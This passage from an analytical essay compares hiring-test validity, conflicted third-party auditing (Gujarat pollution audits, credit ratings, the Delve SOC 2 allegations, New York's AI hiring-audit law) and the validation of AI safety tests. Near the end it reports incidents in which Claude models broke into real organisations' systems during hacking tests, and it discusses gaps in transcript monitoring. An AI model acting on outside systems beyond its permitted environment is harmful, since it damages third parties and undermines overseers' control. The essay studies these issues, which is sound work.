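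So far, the standard for judging these tools has been whether they predict performance, but an employer could buy one for another purpose and get good value. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether ceremony makes organizations less effective overall. They thought confidence and good faith might get the best effort out of people whose work is hard to supervise.

Attracting applicants is probably the best example of a benefit that doesn't depend on prediction. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer can describe the job, answer questions and persuade a good candidate to accept. This matters more when applicants are scarce. An employer may then care less about ranking candidates than about keeping them interested.

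The benefit would have to be large to make up for the lost accuracy, at least when applicants are plentiful. In the earlier example, structured interviews yielded about 26 more good hires than unstructured ones. If structured interviews drove applicants away at random, about 580 of the 1,000 would have to leave before both methods yielded the same number of good hires. That number would be lower if the best candidates left first. König and colleagues cite research in which unpopular methods caused few applicants to withdraw, and they think employers are "unnecessarily anxious" about losing applicants this way.

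An employer can also get much of the benefit without giving up accuracy. Klehe describes the multimodal interview, which combines structured questions with informal conversation and a preview of the job. It predicts performance satisfactorily, and applicants accept it. Alternatively, a company could have one person assess the candidate and another sell the job.

Starting a conversation is a reasonable use for a personality questionnaire. A manager and a new employee might find it easier to discuss how they like to work if each has a printed profile to disagree with. The profile needn't predict anything for this to help. But buyers should compare the questionnaire with cheaper ways to start the same conversation, such as a list of questions. A questionnaire used mainly in team meetings can also do harm if somebody later consults the results when deciding on a promotion.

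An assessment that does not predict performance can also settle disputes. Suppose two managers have argued for a week about two equally good candidates. Either choice would serve the company equally well, so they could toss a coin, but the losing manager might not accept the result. A consultant's report gives both managers a respectable reason to stop arguing. This is useful, but only if at least one of them believes the report is accurate. If the candidates are in fact unequal, a report with no predictive value will also pick the wrong one about half the time.

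The harm a weak tool does therefore depends on what it replaces. A company that uses handwriting analysis only to break ties loses little more than the fee. If it rejects strong applicants because of their handwriting, it loses their work, and they lose a job for no good reason. Those applicants gain nothing from the company's improved reputation, so the purchase can be rational for the employer but bad overall.

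### Telling a signal from a mistake

A company may buy a useless test because it wants to look careful or because it believes the test works, and the purchase alone doesn't show which. The simplest check is to ask buyers what they believe, in a setting where they have no reason to pretend. In the survey by Fisher and colleagues, 22.3% of HR practitioners thought a skilled graphologist could help predict job performance, only 47% recognized this as false, and the rest were unsure. Many buyers of graphology could therefore be making an honest mistake.

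A survey can't show whether the belief causes the purchase. To find out more, researchers could run an experiment in which they give a random half of a seller's customers clear evidence that the test doesn't predict performance. Customers who had mistakenly believed that it did should buy less of it, while those who wanted a signal to outsiders should keep buying it as long as outsiders remained impressed. The researchers would have to check that customers believed the evidence, because people sometimes dismiss research that threatens their opinion of their own judgement.

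The opposite experiment would keep the evidence the same and change who can see the purchase. If the board, applicants and regulators will never know about the test, a company that buys it for show should lose interest, while a company that trusts it should want it just as much.

The timing of adoption provides weaker evidence. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied how American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. These rules replaced political patronage with hiring on merit. Where the state did not require them, a city's characteristics predicted whether it adopted them early, but not whether it adopted them late. This suggests that the first cities had a problem to solve and that later ones joined because the rules had become normal. But the later cities might also have reasonably inferred that such widely used rules worked.

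Managers may also keep using a method out of habit. Klehe cites a 2002 study in which the best predictor of whether hiring managers intended to use a method was how often they had used it before. A manager who has always held unstructured interviews may never have considered whether they work, and so may be neither signalling nor mistaken about the research.

Hiring records could help to separate these cases. If scores have no effect on who gets the job, the company is paying for information it ignores, which is difficult to explain by faith in the test. Even then, the personnel department may have bought the test because it trusted it, and department heads may have ignored the results. The researcher would need to find out whether the buyers know that nobody uses the scores, and whether they keep paying once they know.

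## What changes when the assessed party pays the assessor

An employer that buys a bad hiring test ends up with worse staff, so it has a reason to want an accurate test even if it can't tell which tests are accurate. An AI company that pays for an audit and publishes the result has less reason to want accuracy, because the audit assesses its own system. If that system has faults, an accurate report could drive customers away.

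| | Hiring test | Published AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is assessed | Job applicants | The AI company or its system |
| Who chooses and pays the assessor | The employer | The AI company |
| Who relies on the result | The employer | Customers, regulators and the public |
| Who loses most if a bad candidate or system passes | The employer | Customers and the public |

AI companies sometimes want an assessment to find problems. A company that privately hires a red team before releasing a model can fix the faults the team finds before they become public. It is then relying on the result for its own decisions, much as an employer does. The conflict arises when the company wants to show the result to someone else. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers give assessors non-public information, they can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor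 publishes. A company with that much control can commission an assessment privately and decide whether to publish it after seeing the result.

Informing buyers would also help less when the buyer is the one being assessed. Hiring tests are credence goods, meaning that buyers can't easily judge their quality even after using them, so employers who learned to judge them would presumably buy better ones. But an AI company may already know more about its system than the auditor does, and teaching it to recognize a thorough audit might just help it avoid one. The people who need the audit to be accurate usually have no say in who carries it out.

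### When it pays to shade a report

To shade a report is to make it more favourable than the evidence warrants. An assessor who cared only about money would do this whenever:

income lost by honesty > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a client brings an assessor $100,000 of profit a year and would stay for three more years if it liked the report. An honest but damaging report would then lose the assessor $300,000. The assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that outsiders would discover a report shaded in the client's favor, in which case lost business and damages would cost it $5 million. The expected cost of shading the report is therefore $100,000, so shading is profitable unless the chance of discovery is at least 6%. The table shows how the result changes in other circumstances.

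| Situation | Income lost by honesty | Chance of exposure | Cost of exposure | Expected cost of shading | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $300,000 | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| Someone rechecks more of the work | $300,000 | 10% | $5 million | $500,000 | No |
| The client can't replace the assessor | $0 | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | No |
| Rechecks, but the assessor has little to lose | $300,000 | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | Yes |

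This calculation leaves out the harm to other people. If a faulty AI system did $10 billion of damage, an assessor worth $5 million could lose only about $5 million before it went bankrupt. The problem is worse when failures are rare, because an assessor might wrongly approve a dangerous system and never be exposed if the failure that would have proved the report wrong doesn't happen.

Few assessors would reason this coldly, and many would be honest even if it lost them money. But assessors can also shade their findings without meaning to. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

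### Clients who can choose

Suppose ten firms offer audits, and nine would report a serious fault while one would hide it. If a regulator assigned auditors at random, a company with such a fault would have a 10% chance of getting the lenient firm. If the company chooses its own auditor, it only has to find that firm. The result then depends on the most lenient auditor in the market, and the other nine have to decide how many clients they are willing to lose by reporting faults.

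A company can also get a misleading result from auditors who are all honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe system. If their mistakes are independent, a company that hires five of them to assess an unsafe system and publishes only the best report has a 41% chance of getting a pass (1 − .9⁵). This is the same selective reporting as publishing only a test's significant correlations, except that the assessed party does the selecting.

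Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models a market in which agencies can overstate quality to win business, borrowers can choose to buy only favorable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. In this model, competition between agencies can make the market less efficient because it gives borrowers more ratings to choose from. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when there are more trusting investors and failures are less likely to damage an agency's reputation. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro suggested making borrowers pay before they see the rating and making agencies disclose every rating they produce. Duflo and colleagues note that New York's attorney general had reached an agreement with rating agencies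 on upfront payment in 2008.

There is some evidence that agencies behave this way. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is suggestive, but companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be unusual in other ways.

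Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) shows that a certificate can be nearly worthless to buyers even if nobody lies. In its model, a certifier learns a product's exact quality and chooses how much to tell buyers. In a simple version, products' values to customers are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, and sellers know their own product's value but customers don't. The certifier announces that a product has met its minimum standard, which every product meets. Customers assume that anything without a certificate is worthless. They will pay $50,000, the average value, for a certified product, so the certifier can charge just under $50,000 for the certificate. Every seller pays, because it would sell nothing without one.

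The certifier takes almost all the money, and customers learn nothing about which products are better. If it published each product's exact worth, it would earn less because sellers of poor products would not seek certification. The most profitable fee would then be $25,000, which only the better half of sellers would pay, so the certifier would make an average of $12,500 per seller instead of nearly $50,000.

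Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. The credit-rating model reaches a different result, but it also assumes a different audience. In Lizzeri's model, customers understand exactly what each certificate means, so a good seller gains by going to a certifier that reveals more. In the credit-rating model, some investors take ratings at face value, so a borrower gains by going to the agency that rates it most favorably. Which model fits AI audits better depends partly on whether customers and regulators can tell a demanding audit from an easy one. Some can, but it seems optimistic to assume that most can.

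Some clients will pay extra for a strict auditor, because a company with a good system wants a report that sceptics will believe. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in a market where false reports were common.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and shut down plants that broke pollution limits.

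Hardly anyone trusted the reports. Factories told the researchers that they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit (then roughly $500), but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry groups had asked the High Court to abolish the scheme because the regulator did nothing with the results.

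Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a two-year trial, in which:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
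- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more, at 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of these plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare both groups' reports with the new readings.

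Where plants chose and paid the auditor, the reports were badly wrong. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Inventing a number slightly below the limit was cheaper than measuring and less conspicuous than reporting very low emissions.

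Across all pollutants, auditors at these plants reported about 85% of readings as legal, when about 56% were. The new arrangement cut that 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants in the trial than at plants that had hired them directly, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

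The factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up. The size of the result depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11. They argued that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a record of violations.

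The trial changed every part of the shading rule at once. Assigned auditors had no client to lose by being honest, repeat visits made exposure more likely, and better pay gave auditors more to lose. The researchers can't say how much each change contributed, though reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began. They also thought the changes depended on each other. Auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more honestly if nobody checked their work, and checks would do less if plants could still reward leniency by choosing the auditor.

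The trial is still the best evidence that letting the assessed party choose and pay the assessor can corrupt assessments, but its findings may not hold in other settings. It lasted only two years, and the engineers who checked the audits might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report, and the dirtiest plants seem to have been less likely to file one. If audits of AI companies are voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could also opt out.

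Pollution is also unusually easy to recheck. An engineer can put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later and compare the reading with the auditor's. Some parts of an AI audit could be rechecked that way, such as a model's score on a fixed set of questions. An auditor's opinion that a company manages its risks well is much harder to score, so the bonus for accuracy would be difficult to copy. Assigning the auditor, which has been proposed for AI audits, wouldn't depend on having a number to check.

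### Factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands have their suppliers' factories audited for problems such as child labour and blocked fire exits. Sometimes the brand pays the auditor and sometimes the factory does, so both arrangements in the first table occur in the same industry. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

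This study was observational, and nobody counted the violations that auditors had missed, so factories that pay for their own audits might just be better run. But the finding is consistent with the Gujarat trial, where researchers had a second set of measurements.

Auditors also reported fewer violations if they had visited the factory before, if the team had less training or experience, or if everyone on the team was male. They may have reported fewer on return visits because they had grown friendly with managers, or because factories had fixed what the auditors found last time. The result for training is harder to explain by incentives. An assessor with no conflict of interest can still miss violations, so changing who pays would solve only part of the problem.

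### The accusations against Delve

Software companies that sell to large businesses usually need a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on their security controls. Many AI companies already buy these reports, which cover data security and provide little evidence about whether an AI model is safe. A recent case involves Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve sells software to prepare companies for SOC 2 audits, and its customers included AI companies such as Lovable.

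In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers, accused Delve of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms approved them without real checks. DeepDelver also alleged that more than 99% of customers over the previous six months had gone through one of two audit firms, and that Delve's software came with evidence already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened.

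The accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet of customers' audit reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes the analysis, which found nearly identical standard wording in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The auditor's conclusion was identical in all 259 reports of the more demanding type, which covers how controls worked over a period of time, and included the same sentence with a word missing.

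Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied all this. The company said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also said that reports resemble one another because everyone in the industry uses standard templates, and that the board minutes were drafts for customers to edit.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded more in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, had stopped any automation that touched the auditors' work, and offered customers free repeat audits. But Kaushik called the accusations a mixture of fabrication and selective evidence, and alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences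 to steal its data.

The two sides agree that Delve supplied ready-made text and that the reports shared much of it. They dispute whether auditors did any real testing. The identical wording can't settle this, because auditors often use standard language for their opinions, and a missing word repeated 259 times shows only that people copied a template without proofreading it. The allegation that conclusions existed before the period under review had ended is more serious, if true. By Delve's own account, customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls, which is at least an odd order.

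Delve's price is another reason for suspicion. DeepDelver recalls that Delve first asked for $15,000, but when the customer mentioned a competitor, it came down to $6,000, including a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt to break into the customer's systems). Even if the whole $6,000 went to the test, that would be only $30 an hour. DeepDelver adds that the customer never got the test, although its public security page listed it as done. In Gujarat, too, the price of an audit was too low to cover the work. But a start-up with plenty of investors' money might sell at a loss to gain customers, so a low price doesn't prove that nobody did the work.

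DeepDelver's account of the customer's own behaviour is perhaps more revealing, because it is embarrassing to the person telling it. The company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and it closed deals using a security page that overstated its protections. Unlike an employer who believes in graphology, this customer had a fairly good idea of what it was buying, but the firms that relied on its security claims did not. The customer was also partly a victim, since it faced legal risks if the paperwork was worthless.

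Inc. reports that Lovable and two other Delve customers have since announced they were moving to rival platforms. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, has parted ways with it, according to *The Delve Scandal* by Captain Compliance, which itself sells compliance services. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has been closely watching firms that do SOC 2 audits, including those that use outside software to produce them in large numbers. The AICPA treats identical reports and testing procedures as a warning sign, which is a concern about the whole market and not a finding against Delve.

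Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* connects Delve to a data breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies. Lisa Gill filed a class action against Mercor on April 1, 2026, alleging that it lacked basic security protections. A court could agree with her without deciding whether Delve's reports were genuine.

The loss of customers shows that exposure can be expensive, but exposure had been unlikely. A business that asked a supplier for its SOC 2 report would see only that one report, which might look normal. The repetition became obvious only after a leak let someone read hundreds of reports side by side.

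## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software

New York City makes employers publish audits of their hiring software, so anyone can compare them, whereas outsiders could compare the reports of Delve's customers only because someone leaked them. Hiring software also belongs to both markets compared so far. An employer buys it to choose staff, as it might buy an integrity test, and the city treats it as an AI system that needs an audit.

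### Who needs an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. The employer is responsible for complying, even though most employers rent the software from a vendor.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines which hiring tools need an audit. The software must use machine learning or similar methods to produce an output such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The employer must also rely on that output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other evidence. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, needs an audit. If it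 lowers the score's weight to 35% and raises the interview's to 35%, it no longer needs one, although it uses the same software and would mostly choose the same people.

An auditor is independent if it had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, doesn't work for the employer or the vendor, and has no financial interest in either, though the audit fee evidently doesn't count as one. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them. A vendor can arrange an audit, and an employer can rely on it if the employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rules therefore prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there.

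The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

The audit has to compare how different groups fare, using this formula:

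impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

The department's rule includes a worked example of software that screens résumés. These are the figures for its four largest racial and ethnic groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | .97 |
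| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | .95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | .84 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity, for a total of 23 ratios in the example. The only one below .80, the threshold of the federal four-fifths rule, is the .789 for Native American women, of whom there were 17. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, including this one, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

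Some tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to decide how high a score is enough. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. That can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, then 6% of women and 14% of men get an interview, a ratio of .43.

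### Why a random tool can pass

The calculation does not depend on whether the people selected can do the job. In the earlier example of 800 white and 200 Black applicants competing for 300 places, a worthless test met the four-fifths rule, while a test that predicted performance failed it. A program that filled the 300 places at random would have a ratio of .80 or higher about 94% of the time.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so "passing" an audit is a loose term. New York copied the calculation from the federal guidelines but left out the duty to validate tests with low ratios. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

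The city wanted to expose discrimination, and choosing applicants by lottery doesn't discriminate. A law can reasonably deal with one problem at a time. But an applicant or a manager who hears that a tool has had an independent audit could easily think that someone has checked whether it works.

If there isn't enough data from real applicants, an auditor may use "test data" instead, and the city sets no requirements for how to produce it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) reports cases in which the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. In a large sample, random scores will give selection-rate ratios near 1, whatever the real software does. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. About 16% of the audit reports collected for the paper used test data of some kind, so most didn't have this problem.

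### How many employers posted an audit

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

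The students found no audit for some 95% of employers, but the study can't show how many of those employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

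The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers such as shops and warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices employers emailed. Still, the number of posted audits is very low for a city of New York's size. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

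### Signs of selective posting

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that the students found were below .80. Yet people who worked in the audit industry told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below .80. Several auditors also said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below .80 for two groups, and didn't answer when Wright and colleagues asked about it. The employer may have stopped using the software.

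An employer has a fairly strong reason to hide a bad audit. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fine for not posting one could in theory reach $547,500 a year, while publishing a ratio of .60 could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit for much more. McDaniel and his colleagues looked for the same kind of selective reporting in test vendors' manuals, though here a law was supposed to prevent it. The federal government has retreated from such lawsuits since April 2025, which may have weakened the motive a little, but applicants can still sue.

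Later evidence makes the selection look less severe. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below .80, so employers do publish some unflattering figures. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single low one may come from a handful of applicants.

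Missing data may matter more than missing audits. Applicants often decline to give their race or sex, and 83% of the audits reported leaving out some applicants for this reason. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if everyone with missing information belonged to that group:

selected / (applicants + missing) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing)

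The city's example has 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 27%, and the impact ratio would be .51 instead of .84. If the software had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Across the real audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of ratios could have been below .80 under the first, worst-case assumption. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

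Several employers' audits of products from HireVue, which sells video interviews and other assessments, contained identical numbers. DCI Consulting Group had done all of these audits. The explanation may be innocent, because the rules let employers who use the same tool pool their data. But readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit, and employers can set very different cutoffs for the same tool.

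Some companies claimed much more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had reported a failure.

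### What the auditors say

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Auditors had great difficulty getting data. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor often holds the records, and the law puts no duty on vendors. The interviewees also disagreed about who should count as a legitimate auditor. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

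Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. They blamed industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies thought theirs were exempt. Some of the researchers had taken part in the public consultation on the rules, and not every auditor agreed to an interview. But Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for a company that makes software for these audits, also criticize the law. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* describes problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of its data.

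### Enforcement

The department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In its guidance, the department asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. The city received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city misdirected 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. The city had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17.

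That comparison is probably the most useful result in the review. The Comptroller repeated part of the original check to see whether the result would be the same, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Null compliance makes it hard to prove that any one company broke the law, but it can't explain why two public bodies reached such different counts.

The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. Law firms and audit firms gain when employers worry about enforcement, and the department has many other laws to enforce.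 When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. Tougher enforcement would presumably produce more audits, but they would still measure the same thing.

### Unstable scores

Other researchers have tested what the city's audits leave out. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction in AI Hiring*, Rhea and colleagues (2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer an applicant's personality from a résumé or an online profile. They tested only whether each product gave the same person similar scores when something irrelevant changed, and took no position on whether personality predicts job performance.

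Crystal frequently gave the same résumé different scores depending on whether it was submitted as a PDF or as plain text. Rhea and colleagues considered both products too unstable to be valid tests. The products lacked reliability, which even the Myers-Briggs scales have to a reasonable degree. Such a product could still do very well in a New York audit, because this kind of noise needn't favour any group.

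Consumer Reports' *New Research* recounts that a reporter answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German, and the app gave her 6 out of 9 for competence in English. One interview can't show how often the app made such mistakes, but it suggests that either nobody had tried this fairly obvious check, or somebody had tried it and sold the product despite the result.

### HireVue's audit and its validity evidence

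HireVue commissioned an audit before any law required one. In January 2021 it announced that ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, had found that HireVue's assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, disputed that description after reading the report. In *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021), he objected that the audit covered only one use, a test for early-career applicants. It had not examined the facial analysis that critics had attacked. HireVue said around the same time that it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments.

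Engler objected mainly to HireVue's announcement of the audit, since an auditor can do honest work on a narrow question. HireVue chose the question and described the answer to the public. Readers who saw only the announcement couldn't tell how much of HireVue's business the audit covered.

HireVue has better evidence on whether its scores predict performance. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked for the company, tested software that scores video interviews. The software's scores correlated at .66 on average with human ratings of the same skills. In samples from five organizations, they correlated at .24 with measures of job performance, before any correction. If those measures had a reliability of .60, a common assumption for supervisors' ratings, correcting for measurement error would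 raise the figure to about .31. That would match the revised estimate for cognitive ability tests and be well above the .19 for unstructured interviews.

This is far more evidence than graphologists had, but it comes from the seller. Given the dispute over integrity tests, a careful buyer would want an independent team to repeat the work. The construct validity is also doubtful. Scores for supposedly different skills correlated at .58, not far below the .66 correlation between software and human ratings of the same skill, so the software may mostly measure how well people interview in general.

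The best independent evidence in favour of AI interviews concerns a different kind of product. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment company hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in every case. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI.

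This result is striking because the recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. But the last two percentages are almost equal, so the people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for a month as the others. The AI helped the company hire more people, but there is no sign in these figures that it picked better ones. People still judged the interviews, so the experiment didn't test automated scoring and isn't evidence for software that ranks applicants.

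## Whether AI safety tests and red-teaming measure what people need to know

New York's audits cover whom the software selects but not how well those people later work. Safety tests of AI models can have a similar gap. A test might show that a model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but a regulator or customer wants to know how much harm the model will do when millions of people use it. The refusal rate helps them only if it predicts that harm.

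### Harms that later records can check

Some harms are common enough to count, such as chatbots giving wrong medical advice or coding agents deleting files they should have left alone. Developers keep records of much of how their models are used, so they could compare a model's test results with what it did afterwards, as an employer compares employees' test scores with their job performance.

Validation would be very slow if each model counted as one case. By the formula used earlier for hiring tests, it takes 85 cases to detect a correlation of .30 reliably, and a developer releases only a few major models a year. But a developer could instead count each kind of task as a case. It could test one model on 200 kinds of task before release, from tax advice to database repair, then record how often the model failed at each in real use and correlate those failure rates with the test results.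 With 200 cases, it could detect a correlation of .20. This would show whether the test finds a model's weak spots, but not whether it ranks different models correctly.

Incidents provide a cruder check. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the chance of one type of harm from its models as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

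Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts the first search had missed, while preparing material for METR, which evaluates AI models.

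Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. No employer has a record like this of everything its staff did. The search could still have missed something, because it looked for particular signs, such as web addresses, and relied on one of the company's own models to review the flagged transcripts.

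Catastrophes are much harder to use as a criterion, because nobody can wait for enough of them to calculate a correlation. If each new model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an assessor who called every model safe without looking would have about a 90% chance of being right ten times in a row (.99¹⁰). Similarly, managers can look like good judges of applicants when most applicants would have succeeded anyway.

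For rare harms, assessors have to build an argument from separate judgments about whether the model could cause the harm, whether it shows any tendency to, and whether safeguards would stop it. Researchers can check some of these judgments with data, such as how many planted attacks a safeguard catches, but they can't check the final estimate of the harm's probability in the same way.

### How much a clean record rules out

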